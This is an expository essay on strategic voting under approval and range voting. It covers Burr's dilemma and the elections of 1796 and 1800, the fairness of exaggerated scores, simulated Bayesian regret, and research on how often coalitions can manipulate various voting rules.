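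The game is more symmetrical with approval ballots. If all 60 supporters of the allies approve both, A1 and A2 tie at 60, and a fair draw gives each group an expected utility of 9. If only one group shades, its utility rises to 10 and the other group's falls to 8. If both shade, both get 0. Nagel points out that none of these outcomes is satisfactory. Full cooperation ends in a tie, and all-out competition turns approval voting back into the plurality voting it was supposed to replace.

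### Would finer scores or better polls help?

Warren Smith and Tom Smith, who are unrelated, accept that Nagel has a valid point but think that range voting makes the problem milder. They suggest that a voter could give one ally 99 and the other 97 on a scale from 0 to 99, which expresses a preference without doing much damage to the pair.

The suggestion helps if the groups coordinate. In the example, both groups could lower their score for the other group's candidate from 8 to 4, and A1 would still win with 426 points to A2's 414 and B's 400. If both went down to 3, B would win. An agreement never to go below 4 would keep B out, and approval voting doesn't allow this compromise on a single ballot. But the first group to break the agreement can gain. If A1's supporters lower A2 to 3, A2 has 383 points and can't win, so A2's supporters must give A1 at least 4 to stop B from winning.

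Individual voters have even less reason to stop at 97. If the most likely near tie is between the allies, scores of 99 and 0 have about fifty times as much effect on it as scores of 99 and 97. The equivalence theorem implies that finer scores can't remove the dilemma for fully strategic voters in a large electorate. Finer scores help only if some voters prefer to be honest or follow a group's instructions.

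The undated web page *"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system* also argues that better polls would show the allies' supporters the danger in time. When each ally's supporters lower their scores for the other ally, the result isn't a voting equilibrium, because they are acting on a forecast that puts both allies ahead of B, and their votes make that forecast false. Once polls show B in the lead, both groups should give both allies a 10.

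If everyone reacts at once, however, the allies rise to 600 points each, the next poll shows B far behind, and both groups start shading again. Polls help more when voters react gradually, as in Durand and colleagues' simulated campaigns, or when voters settle on one ally as B's main rival. The last poll before the election can still show B far behind and lead both groups to shade.

The other reply is that B's supporters should be strategic too. If they think the race is between A1 and A2, they should use their scores to influence it. Suppose 25 of B's 40 supporters slightly prefer A1 to A2, and the other 15 slightly prefer A2. When each also gives a 10 to the ally they prefer, mutual shading produces totals of 560 for A1, 440 for A2 and 400 for B. The forecast that the allies are ahead is now correct, and A1, the Condorcet winner, is elected.

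This is a good reply if both sides believe the same forecast. But the extra points from B's supporters defeat B, so supporters who see that the allies are splitting their vote should withhold those points. The danger arises when the allies' supporters think B is out of the race, while B's supporters either know better or don't care which ally wins. According to the web page, it is illogical to assume that only one side votes strategically, but Nagel would probably answer that a public quarrel between the allies could create this asymmetry.

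The reason the allies' supporters disagree may also matter. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) distinguishes voters who want the same thing but have different information from voters whose preferences really conflict. When voters differ only in their information, approval voting can solve the coordination problem, while plurality and two-round elections can't. Approval voting can still solve it if some voters have opposite preferences, as long as there aren't too many of them.

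### What happened in 1800

In the first four American presidential elections, each member of the Electoral College cast two votes without ranking them. The candidate with the most votes became president if a majority of electors had voted for him, and the runner-up became vice president. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thomas Jefferson, Aaron Burr and the Election of 1800*, the Republicans' first choice in 1800 was Jefferson and their second was Burr. But all their electors voted for both, so the two tied at 73 votes and the House of Representatives had to choose between them.

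The Federalists had avoided this problem. According to the National Constitution Center, one of their electors voted for John Jay so that John Adams would finish ahead of his running mate. A party that can instruct its electors needs only one of them to withhold a vote from the running mate, so the Republican tie looks more like a blunder than Nagel allows.

Smith and Smith object that the alleged disaster didn't happen in 1800. They are right that vote splitting didn't elect Adams, since Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of him. But Nagel's argument also covers ties, and the tie between Jefferson and Burr is an example of the kind that follows full cooperation.

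The election of 1796 came closer to the other danger, that voters who shade between allies will let an opponent win. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* lists 71 votes for Adams, 68 for Jefferson, 59 for Thomas Pinckney and 30 for Burr. Adams won the presidency, but many of his electors had withheld their second vote from Pinckney, his running mate, so his opponent Jefferson took second place and became vice president.

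Neither election was a pure test of approval voting. According to the same web page, electors could support only two candidates, and awarding the vice presidency to the runner-up may have changed how they voted. Republicans who wanted Burr as vice president had a reason to vote for him even if they felt sure that Jefferson would beat Adams. Voters filling a single office would not have this reason to cooperate, so the tie of 1800 may make cooperation look easier than it would be in such an election.

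Burr's own conduct is also hard to interpret. According to the web page, he urged Congress to choose Jefferson. *Aaron Burr And The Electoral Tie Of 1801*, a law journal article, describes his refusal to promise to step aside if elected and defends it as principled. In either case, he acted after the electors had voted, so his conduct does little to explain why the electors didn't shade.

*"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system* offers only one fairly clear modern example, the Portuguese presidential election of 1986, which didn't use approval voting. The right had a single major candidate, who received 46 percent in the first round, while three candidates split the left's vote. One of the three, Mário Soares, narrowly won the runoff. Under approval voting, each of the left's candidates might have had reason to discourage supporters from also approving the other two.

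According to the page, the dilemma is probably real but does little harm, judging by simulations that measure how much utility a voting rule loses compared with always electing the best candidate. But voters on every side were strategic in those simulations, so, also according to the page, the simulations could detect little or none of the problem. They can't show that the problem is small when one side misreads the race.

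Nagel's 2007 article recommended more research on instant runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the count repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first choices. Smith and Smith reply that voting honestly can also hurt voters under this rule, because they may need to abandon their favorite to stop someone worse. They name three elections where that would probably have happened (France in 2007, Peru in 2006 and Chile in 1970) and one example of the Burr dilemma, but concede that four examples are too few to show which problem is more common.

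## Who gains and who loses when only some voters exaggerate

A ballot's influence on the contest between the two front-runners equals the difference between the scores it gives them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a sincere voter who scores them 7 and 5 has a fifth of the influence of a voter who exaggerates to 10 and 0. If everyone exaggerated, all voters who prefer one front-runner to the other would have equal influence.

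Suppose 55 voters prefer A and 45 prefer B, all by 2 points, so A leads by 20. Each voter who exaggerates adds 8 points to their own side. If j of A's supporters and k of B's do so, B wins when

90 + 8k > 110 + 8j, which means k − j > 2.5.

Three of B's supporters can elect B by exaggerating if all of A's supporters stay sincere. If 20 of A's supporters exaggerate, B needs 23 exaggerators to win. If equal numbers exaggerate on each side, the effects cancel out and A keeps the 20-point lead.

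When B wins this way, the 42 sincere supporters of B gain just as much as the three who exaggerated. If some of A's supporters exaggerated too, they lose along with their sincere allies. Exaggeration helps sincere voters who support the same candidate and harms those who support the opponent, so its effect on sincere voters depends on whether it is more common on the other side.

### Two elections with 99 voters

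Ballots can become so unequal that one voter who scores A at 0 and B at 100 outweighs 98 voters who each prefer A by one point. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) gives this example with a scale from 0 to 99, and B still wins by a point.

The same paper includes a smaller version of the simulation in which nine of 999 voters changed the winner of a landslide election. This version has 99 voters, B stands half a standard deviation to the right of A, and each rating is 3 minus the distance between voter and candidate. Voters prefer A by a landslide, 59 to 40, and A's average rating is 2.224 to B's 2.125. When the six voters farthest to the right exaggerate by giving B a 3 and A a 0.174, B wins with an average of 2.208 to A's 2.166.

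Under range voting, five of these voters are enough to overturn A's lead, one fewer than six, because the lead is about 9.8 points in total and each voter can shift the margin by 2.3. Four could be enough if they were the B supporters nearest the midpoint between the candidates. Sincere ballots in this electorate separate A and B by at most 0.5 points, while an exaggerated ballot separates them by 2.8 and so outweighs any five sincere ones.

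Two of A's supporters could undo the damage by exaggerating in return, so the example depends on only one side being strategic. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* suggests that one candidate's supporters may be readier to exaggerate if they expect to lose an honest vote, or if their candidate has promised them something valuable, such as a tax cut. Its suggestion that selfish voters may gather behind one candidate because the other favours idealistic social programs is more speculative. The fear of losing seems the most important reason, since it applies to the side whose exaggeration can change the winner.

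### Should every voter have equal influence?

Critics generalize from such examples. They argue that voters are equals and should have equal influence, but that range voting gives extra power to voters who calculate how to score strategically, because only some people exaggerate even though anyone can.

The strength of the objection depends on what equal influence means. Darlington holds that a voter who loves A and loathes B should help A no more than one who slightly prefers A. Range voting fails that standard even if everybody is honest, because the rule is meant to give strong preferences more weight. A supporter of range voting can therefore consistently reject the standard. The milder standard that equally strong preferences should count equally is harder to reject. Sincere range ballots meet it if voters' scores are comparable, but exaggeration violates it.

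Another standard concerns only the ballots voters could cast. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, require that every possible ballot have an opposite that exactly cancels it. Range voting meets this standard. For example, the ballots 8, 6, 0 and 2, 4, 10 together give every candidate 10 points, so they don't change the gaps between candidates. Plurality voting fails when there are three candidates, because cancelling a vote for A would require voting for both B and C. Wolk and colleagues, one of whom directs a group that campaigns for some of the rules they discuss, connect this test with the United States Supreme Court's 1964 demand that votes have the same weight as nearly as practicable.

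Under range voting, every voter can have the same influence, but a voter who scores the front-runners 7 and 5 on a 0–10 scale uses only a fifth of it. The test doesn't cover whether that matters.

Defenders of range voting can reply that a small gap may honestly express a weak preference. A voter who scores the front-runners 7 and 5 has asked for little say in which of them wins, just as someone who stays home has asked for none. This is a good answer to the complaint that sincere voters with weak preferences lose to sincere voters with strong ones, but it doesn't explain why another voter with an equally weak preference should get five times as much influence by scoring them 10 and 0.

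A small gap between a voter's scores for the front-runners, A and B, does not always mean a weak preference. A voter who detests C may have had to score A and B close together at the top of the scale, even though the choice between them matters a great deal to that voter. The sincere scores then understate what is at stake between A and B, and exaggerating would correct this.

### Why some voters leave influence unused

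Some voters score sincerely because they haven't noticed that they could do better by exaggerating. Others take the ballot as a request for their opinion and feel they should answer truthfully. Still others give honest scores to help find the candidate who is best for the whole group, and they know what they are giving up. The complaint of unfairness is much stronger on behalf of voters who followed the instructions without realizing that others would ignore them.

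Darlington thinks the strategy will be obvious to most voters in a two-candidate race. If he is right, the inequality shouldn't last. He predicts that when a candidate wins with fewer supporters than the opponent, the losing side will suspect exaggeration and exaggerate in the next election, until everyone does it and range voting becomes majority rule. The easier exaggeration is to discover, then, the less unfair it is, but the less the scores show about how strongly people feel. The unfairness lasts longest where one group keeps learning the strategy faster than another.

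With three or more serious candidates, voters also need good information to exaggerate well. The earlier voter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 gave up roughly a tenth of the possible gain by voting sincerely under one forecast and a fifth under the other. By exaggerating in the wrong direction, that voter could lose more than half.

Sincere voters can even help strategic ones elect their favorite. Smith adapts an example from the mathematician Donald Saari in which 999 voters like A best, B almost as much and C far less, while one voter has the opposite order. If everyone gives the top score to their first two choices on a scale from 0 to 10, B wins with 10,000 points to A's 9,990. But if 11 of the 999 sincerely give B a 9, B falls to 9,989 and A wins, which is the result the other 988 also wanted. Well-informed strategic voters would have lowered B's score themselves, but the sincere voters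 didn't need a poll to do so. Smith guessed in 2000 that about 10 percent of voters would be honest.

### What exaggeration costs the electorate as a whole

A change of winner can be unfair to A's supporters and still do little harm overall. If sincere scores measure utility on a common scale, replacing A with B lowers total utility by exactly A's sincere lead. Exaggerators can overturn that lead only if they shift the margin by more than the lead itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, one voter can shift the margin by at most 10 points without reversing their sincere order of the two candidates, so three exaggerators can't lower total utility by as much as 30 points, however many people vote.

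In Darlington's second election, A's supporters lose about 27 points in all when B wins, and B's supporters gain about 17. The net loss is 0.1 points per voter on a scale 2.8 points wide. Large losses require many exaggerators. In the earlier election, 100 voters followed the leader rule and elected a candidate with 595 sincere points instead of one with 890.

The Center for Election Science's *Tactical Voting Basics*, written by advocates of range voting, argues that a voting rule should be judged by how good its winners are when people vote strategically, rather than by how vulnerable it is to strategy. A rule that draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can elect a candidate almost everyone dislikes.

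Smith's 2000 paper does this by simulation. A computer assigns each voter a utility for each candidate, simulates an election, and compares the winner's total utility with that of the best candidate. The average shortfall is the rule's Bayesian regret. Smith tried 144 settings, combining six sizes of electorate from 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates, and six ways of generating utilities. Some utilities were purely random, and others depended partly on how much the voter and candidate agreed on one or more issues. Each result is an average over at least 666,666 elections.

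Honest voters stretched their utilities to fill the scale. Strategic voters put two front-runners at opposite ends of the scale and gave every other candidate either the top or the bottom score. The table shows the results for 50 voters, five candidates and two issues, as a percentage of the regret from choosing a winner at random. The Condorcet rule is a ranked rule that elects the candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, whenever there is one.

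| | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 5% | 23% |
| Condorcet rule | 15% | 59% |
| Instant runoff voting | 24% | 61% |
| Plurality voting | 38% | 61% |

Drawing a ballot at random, the rule immune to strategy, scored 86 percent. With three or more candidates, range voting had the lowest regret in every setting, whether voters were honest or strategic. Plurality voting had roughly 3 to 10 times as much regret as range voting when voters were honest and 2.3 to 3 times as much when they were strategic.

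In Smith's two-candidate simulations, range and plurality voting had the same regret because honest voters stretched their scores to fill the scale. The simulations therefore don't cover Darlington's elections, in which honest voters use only part of the scale. They do show what is lost when range voting becomes majority rule, since the majority's choice had less total utility than the loser in about 10 percent of the two-candidate elections.

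The table also shows that range voting's regret more than quadruples when everyone becomes strategic, and that strategic range voting does worse than the Condorcet rule with honest voters. Smith concedes that the Condorcet rule would be better if people exaggerated under range voting but believed that honesty was the best policy when ranking candidates.

### How much depends on the polls

In Smith's simulations, strategic voters all believe the same poll, which is unrelated to their preferences because the program always makes the first two candidates the front-runners, whatever utilities it has generated. Strategic plurality voting then amounts to picking two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them, and the two procedures have almost identical regret in Smith's results. Real front-runners usually have many supporters, so the simulations probably exaggerate the harm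 from strategic voting.

*Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes the writer William Poundstone, who concluded from Smith's data that every system did better with honest voters. Wolk and colleagues got a different result when they polled their simulated voters before each election and added a modest error. Under every rule where paying attention to the polls was to voters' advantage, including approval voting, voters who did so elected more satisfying winners than those who didn't. This shows that strategic voting can help the electorate when polls identify the candidates with a real chance. However, the researchers didn't test range voting, and their comparison for approval voting is between two ways of choosing a threshold, so it doesn't show whether extreme scores improve on sincere middle ones.

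How well voters understand the candidates also matters. In another set of simulations, Smith added large random errors to voters' estimates of their utilities. Range voting still came first, but its lead was small. With 200 voters and five candidates whose utilities were random, plurality voting's regret was only 11 percent higher than range voting's when everyone was honest and 13 percent higher when everyone was strategic.

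### Mixed electorates

Each electorate in Smith's main study is entirely honest or entirely strategic, so one side never takes advantage of the other. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)*, on Smith's website, describes simulations designed to make this problem severe, with one candidate's supporters more strategic than the other's. Range voting's regret rose but stayed below that of instant runoff voting and Condorcet rules. The summary gives no figures, so readers can't judge how close the contest was.

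Smith (2008) also reports that range voting beats every ranked rule in random three-candidate elections with any mixture of honest and strategic voters. These elections give each voter independent random utilities, so they leave out the organized factions that make one-sided exaggeration a problem. Even if range voting wins every such comparison, the comparisons measure average welfare, and a sincere majority could still keep losing narrowly to a strategic minority.

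Regret looks different from the position of a single voter. In a simple model, scores run from 0 to 1, and a voter knows how likely each pair of candidates is to finish as the top two. Afterwards, the voter will wish they had given 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other. The voter's regret is the total distance between these ideal scores and the actual ones. If a candidate has a chance F of being the better of the top two and a chance L of being the worse, a score of s for that candidate adds

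F · (1 − s) + L · s

to the expected regret. This is a straight line in s, so the best score is 1 if F is larger than L and 0 if it is smaller. Suppose the voter likes A best and C least, and the chances are 60 percent for A and B, 30 percent for B and C, and 10 percent for A and C. For B, F is 0.3 and L is 0.6. A sincere score of 0.6 adds 0.48 to the voter's expected regret and a score of 0 adds only 0.3. Extreme ballots are provably best in this model too, so truthful voters are at a disadvantage in a mixed electorate.

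This model and Smith's measure different losses. Here, a voter regrets unused influence, however much better the preferred candidate is. If B's utility were 8 instead of 6, with A at 10 and C at 0, the voter would still give B a 0, although the expected-gain formula would give B the top score with the same chances for each near tie. Smith's regret counts only the utility that society loses through the choice of winner. Exaggeration can therefore be the best choice for each voter while range voting still elects better candidates than rival voting methods.

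### Is manipulation wrong in itself?

Many people would object to a false score even if it did no harm. When critics told the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda that voters could manipulate his voting method, he answered that he had intended it only for honest men. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2008) argues that supporters of democracy shouldn't worry about manipulation, and that some of it is sincere.

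Dowding and van Hees's main example is a Nader supporter who votes for Gore because Nader can't win. Given the alternatives, this voter wants Gore to win and votes to help him do so. In a working version of the article (2006), they compare the choice to buying beer when champagne is too expensive, which nobody would call lying about one's taste in drinks. They call manipulation sincere when a group's members move the outcome they want to the top of their ballots and could not have obtained any outcome they all prefer to it. They prove that manipulation under plurality voting never has to be insincere.

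The proof is about rankings and applies only partly to range voting. Raising a compromise candidate to 10 to elect that candidate resembles the vote for Gore. Lowering a decent rival from 6 to 0 is harder to defend that way, because the voter withholds points they think the rival deserves. In the earlier election that A led by 612 to 608, raising B was not enough and the voter had to lower A. As with stretching, whether this is dishonest depends on whether scores have fixed meanings. If voters are only asked to hand out points, it's hard to identify a lie.

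Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, similarly use two conditions, honest testimony and a suitable reason, to distinguish acceptable political influence in general from manipulation. In voting theory, "manipulation" is only a technical term, so applying it to a vote does not show whether the vote is right or wrong.

Mark Satterthwaite, who proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on ranked ballots, gave five reasons in his 1973 doctoral thesis to want a voting rule that rewards honesty. Strategic voting favours skilled voters, wastes effort on finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes representatives' voting records hard to interpret, and makes results depend on voters' guesses about one another.

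Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information, and that the chance to manipulate gives people a reason to reduce the inequality. A voter who wants to use a ballot well has to learn how the rule works and what other people think, and may begin to compromise with them. They add that people can conceal their preferences even where strategic voting is impossible. In a two-candidate majority election, for instance, supporters of one candidate can pretend to back the rival, so that the rival's real supporters think victory is certain and stay home.

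The educational argument is strongest when there are several serious candidates. With two, voters learn only to give one a 10 and the other a 0, which teaches them nothing about anyone else. Learning is also demanding for people with little time or schooling, who may lose many elections before they catch up.

Smith's simulations suggest another reason to value honesty, which is that everyone can expect a better result on average if all voters are honest than if all are strategic. Yet each voter has a reason to exaggerate whatever the others do, and one who exaggerates while others are honest takes advantage of their restraint. But where everyone expects exaggeration, an honest voter only gives up influence, and it's hard to see why anyone would have a duty to do that.

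Dowding and van Hees themselves acknowledge that manipulation may sometimes cause a great deal of inequality, inefficiency or randomness. One likely case is a committee that tells its members to grade candidates on a scale with fixed meanings. Members who follow the instruction and give the leading candidates 7 and 5 lose influence to those who exaggerate and give them 10 and 0.

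## How often range voting can be manipulated

Gibbard's theorem shows that range voting with three or more candidates can sometimes be manipulated, but not how often. The frequency depends on how many voters are able to exaggerate together. Suppose there are 10,000 voters and the two front-runners are equally popular on average. A given voter has less than a 1 percent chance of being able to change the winner by exaggerating. A few dozen like-minded voters can make the trailing front-runner win about half the time, and a group of unlimited size almost always can.

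### One voter's chance

As before, suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and are independent, with a standard deviation of 3. If A and B have the same average score, the difference between their totals over n ballots has a standard deviation of about 4.24 × √n. The chance that the lead falls within a given range of a few points therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A voter who sincerely scores B 2 points above A can add 8 points to B's side. This changes the result only if A's sincere lead is smaller than 8, which has a probability of about

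8 / (4.24 × √(2πn)).

If A leads by an average of μ points per ballot, the expected total lead grows faster than the random variation as the number of ballots, n, increases. Under the bell curve, the probability is then roughly exp(−nμ²/36) times what it would be if the front-runners were level. The table compares an average lead of zero with one of 0.4 points per ballot.

| Other voters | Front-runners level on average | A ahead by 0.4 points per ballot |
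|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.75% | about 4 × 10⁻²² |

The last figure is only a rough estimate, because the bell curve is unreliable for events this rare, but it shows why a single voter can ignore the chance of changing a lopsided election.

The chance that *some* voter could change the result is a little higher. A large electorate will contain supporters of the trailing candidate who scored the two front-runners only 1 point apart and could add 9 points to that gap by exaggerating. With 10,000 voters and evenly matched front-runners, one of these voters could overturn the lead about 1.7 percent of the time. This chance also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

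Xia (2022) reports in *The Impact of a Coalition* that Shmuel Nitzan showed in 1985 that manipulation becomes less likely in large electorates under range voting, plurality voting and the Borda count. Those early calculations used impartial culture, a model in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of the candidates. Manipulation was more likely with more candidates, but not always with more freedom in awarding points. Unrestricted point voting was reliably more manipulable than the Borda count, and the Borda count more manipulable than plurality voting, only in small electorates.

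### How many voters it takes

Twenty voters who can each shift the margin 8 points toward B can overturn a lead of almost 160 points. With 10,000 voters and evenly matched front-runners, the chance that these twenty are able to elect B is about 15 percent, twenty times the chance for one voter. The chance grows with the size of the group until the group can overturn most of the likely leads, which takes a number of voters proportional to the square root of the total number of voters.

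Xia proved a matching result for ranked rules, including plurality voting, the Borda count and instant runoff voting. Under impartial culture, the probability that a group of at most B voters can manipulate the election is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

"Of order" means the formula gives the probability up to constant factors, which depend on the rule and the number of candidates. The best previous lower bound for a single voter under the Borda count or instant runoff voting was of order 1/n⁶⁷, far too small to be informative. Xia's theorem does not cover range ballots, but the calculation above produces the same pattern for the same reason. Xia also found that the probability becomes exponentially small if the expected result is not close to a tie and the group is no larger than about √n.

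Electing the candidate in last place is much harder, because every candidate has to be close to the lead. For the Borda count and most similar ranked rules with m candidates, Xia puts the probability at order [min(B/√n, 1)]^(m − 1). With three candidates, a single voter's chance is of order 1/n.

We can also ask how many voters it would take to change the winner from A to B. For front-runners who are level on average, the next table gives the number that would be enough in half of the elections A wins. It assumes that each of these voters can add 8 points to B's side.

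| Voters | Front-runners level on average | A ahead by 0.4 points per ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | about 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 358 | about 50,000 |

An electorate 100 times as large needs only 10 times as many exaggerators in the first case but 100 times as many in the second. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, showed that this division also holds for approval voting and nearly all the usual ranked rules. In a large electorate of n independent voters, the number of ballots that must change to achieve a given result is almost certain to be zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. Under range voting, the number is infinite if B's supporters are too few or have no points left to add.

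### Testing for a successful group

Most modern comparisons measure coalitional manipulation, with no limit on the size of the group. They count an election as manipulable if the voters who prefer some other candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely.

For many ranked rules, it is computationally hard to find ballots that let a group elect candidate A, but for range voting only one test is needed. The test is whether A wins when everyone in the group gives A the top score and every other candidate the bottom score. No other ballots could give A more points or the rivals fewer, so if these fail, all others will too. Durand (2015) calls this kind of attack trivial manipulation in *Vers des modes de scrutin moins manipulables*, a doctoral thesis on voting rules that are harder to manipulate.

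In the earlier election, B won by 890 points to 595 when everyone voted sincerely, although 55 of the 100 voters preferred A. If those 55 lower B's score from 8 to 0 and still give A 10 and the third candidate 0, B falls to 450 points and A wins with 595, so the election is manipulable.

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, ran such tests on eight voting rules. Some of the preferences came from the American National Election Studies, surveys in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage formed every contest among the politicians rated in the same presidential election year, including 931 with three candidates. Each contest excluded respondents who gave two of its candidates the same rating. For range voting, the sincere ballots used the ratings stretched to fill the scale.

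The table gives the percentage of these contests that could be manipulated. Minimax is a Condorcet rule that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

| Candidates | Range | Approval | Borda | Plurality | Minimax | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 62.3 | 50.6 | 13.2 |
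| 6 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 92.1 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 22.1 |

More candidates give dissatisfied voters more alternatives to unite behind. With three candidates, raising the challenger to the top score was enough on its own in 21.6 percent of the contests, and lowering the winner to the bottom was enough in 44.8 percent. Lowering probably works more often because the winner is many voters' second choice, so those voters have points to take away.

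Green-Armytage also simulated voters and candidates with random positions on one or more political issues. With four issues and three candidates, range voting was manipulable in 46.9 percent of elections with 99 voters and 46.7 percent with 2,559 voters. The size of the electorate made little difference. Some candidates in this model are more popular than others, so the winner's lead and the number of people who could oppose it both grow with the electorate.

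Under impartial culture, range voting becomes more manipulable by groups as the electorate grows. With three candidates, it was manipulable in 60.6 percent of elections with 9 voters, 84.3 percent with 29, 99 percent with 99, and a rounded 100 percent with 999. A group's chance of success approaches certainty, although a single voter's chance approaches zero. The typical lead is proportional to the square root of the number of voters, while about half of all voters prefer any given challenger to the winner. Together, those voters can shift far more points than they need to overcome the lead.

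Range voting is also easy to manipulate. Green-Armytage tested a simple strategy in which the manipulators give their candidate the best possible score or rank and the sincere winner the worst. To the nearest percent, it worked in 100% of the elections where range voting was manipulable, but in only about two thirds of those where instant runoff voting was. Under instant runoff, some of the manipulators may need to help a weak candidate reach the last round, where their favorite can beat that candidate.

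### How much the assumed sincere ballot matters

Whether range voting looks moderately or extremely manipulable depends on how sincere voters use the scale. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman tested two conventions for this in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), which compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections using two surveys and four mathematical models of voters' preferences. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians from −5 to +5. They constructed 126,637 elections from 610 of these surveys, taken between 1977 and 2008.

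They also treated the survey ratings as utilities and recorded how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total utility when everyone voted sincerely.

| Rule | Manipulable | Elects the candidate with the most utility |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, original ratings | 81.9% | 100% |
| Range voting, stretched ratings | 29.7% | 95.5% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Borda count | 37.7% | 95.4% |
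| Plurality voting | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Instant runoff voting | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 0% | 51.8% |

With the original ratings, range voting scores 100 percent for utility by construction, because it adds up the numbers that define the best candidate. Those ballots also leave the most room to exaggerate. Stretching the ratings cuts the share of manipulable elections by 52 percentage points and lowers the share of elections won by the best candidate by 4.5 points.

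With stretched ballots, 29.7 percent of the German elections and 58.7 percent of the American ones were manipulable, so the rate depends on the electorate as well as the convention for sincere scores. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that results from the two surveys, a model with eight political issues, and one of the standard mathematical models agreed closely about which rules best resist manipulation. The impartial culture model was an outlier, and they regard it as unrealistic because it makes elections too close.

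### Overruling majorities and being overruled by minorities

Part of the case for range voting is that it lets a minority's strong preferences outweigh a majority's weak ones, but the majority can manipulate the result every time this happens. Suppose range voting elects B, although a majority prefers A. If everyone in that majority gives A the top score and every other candidate the bottom score, A receives more than half of the maximum possible total and every other candidate receives less than half, so A wins.

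However, very few of the manipulable German elections were of this kind. Green-Armytage and colleagues also tested a hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses range voting. With the original ratings, the hybrid and range voting elected different candidates in 4.65 percent of the elections. In another 77 percent, they elected the same candidate, but a group could still have overturned range voting's result. Nearly all the elections had a Condorcet winner, so the group would usually have been a minority exploiting the unused parts of the scale, as B's supporters do in Darlington's examples.

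The hybrid was manipulable in only 29.2 percent of the elections, compared with 81.9 percent for range voting. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the hybrid is never manipulable where range voting is not. If no group can overturn A's victory under range voting, then no majority prefers anyone else to A. Apart from exact ties, A must be the Condorcet winner, so the hybrid elects A as well. The voters who prefer B to A already rank B above A, so they can't give B a majority over A by changing their ballots, and therefore can't make B the Condorcet winner. At most they can prevent A from being the Condorcet winner. The hybrid then uses range voting, under which, by assumption, they can't elect B.

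### Results from real ballots

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) checks a theory of ranked rules against two collections of real preferences, from American elections and Netflix users' film ratings. Earlier simulations applied range voting to the same kind of data, using 162 American instant runoff elections (with up to 11 candidates and between 1,560 and 299,107 voters) and 2,243 sets of films, each with at least 1,000 users who had rated every film in the set.

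In both collections, range voting was manipulable more often than any Condorcet-consistent rule could be, meaning any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Manipulation of these rules is limited because no group can change the result for some Condorcet winners. Suppose that for every pair of A's rivals, more than half of the voters prefer A to both. A group trying to elect B consists of people who prefer B to A, so it includes none of the voters who prefer A to both B and C. Those voters still rank A above B and C, so A still beats both. Since C could be any other rival, A remains the Condorcet winner.

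Such a candidate existed in 41 percent of the American elections and 7 percent of the film contests. Condorcet-consistent rules could therefore be manipulable in at most 59 percent of the elections and 93 percent of the film contests. Range voting was manipulable more often than that in both. Instant runoff voting and closely related rules were manipulable in only a few percent of the American elections. In contests among 11 films, groups of users could on average have made almost any losing film win under range voting.

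The American figure is weaker evidence about range voting than it looks, because those voters ranked candidates instead of scoring them. The simulations used made-up scores, produced by spacing the ranked candidates evenly and stretching the result. The Netflix users did give scores, from one to five stars, and had a reason to be honest because accurate ratings improved their recommendations. But they were rating films for themselves, not choosing a common winner.

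Durand's 2015 thesis reached the same broad conclusion using other real data and a wide variety of artificial electorates. It identifies range voting, approval voting and the Borda count as especially vulnerable to manipulation. Green-Armytage cites Nicolaus Tideman's study of 87 elections, which also found these three to be the most manipulable of seven rules, with approval voting the worst.

### Why a manipulable election may go unmanipulated

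These percentages measure how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate an election. Green-Armytage and colleagues call how often voters actually do so a "substantially more difficult question", though they think it reasonable to expect more manipulation where there are more opportunities, other things being equal. The coalition test also treats all opportunities alike. In an electorate of 10,000, it counts an election that 36 people could overturn the same as one that would take 500. Green-Armytage and colleagues suggest that future measures could account for the size of the group, the risk that its plan backfires, and how easily other voters could block it.

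Manipulators also need information about other voters. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) reports on more than 100,000 neural networks trained to cast strategic ballots under eight ranked rules, in committees of 5 to 21 voters. Each network received its own voter's utilities and partial information about the other voters, such as the number of first choices for each candidate. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count well but did poorly against instant runoff voting, even though a voter with full information could often benefit from manipulating it. Comparisons that assume full information can therefore misrepresent how rules perform in practice.

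The experiment did not include range voting, which has less protection of this kind than instant runoff because its manipulators don't have to work out complicated ballots. They only have to agree on a candidate and know that this candidate is close enough to win, which they may learn from a decent poll.

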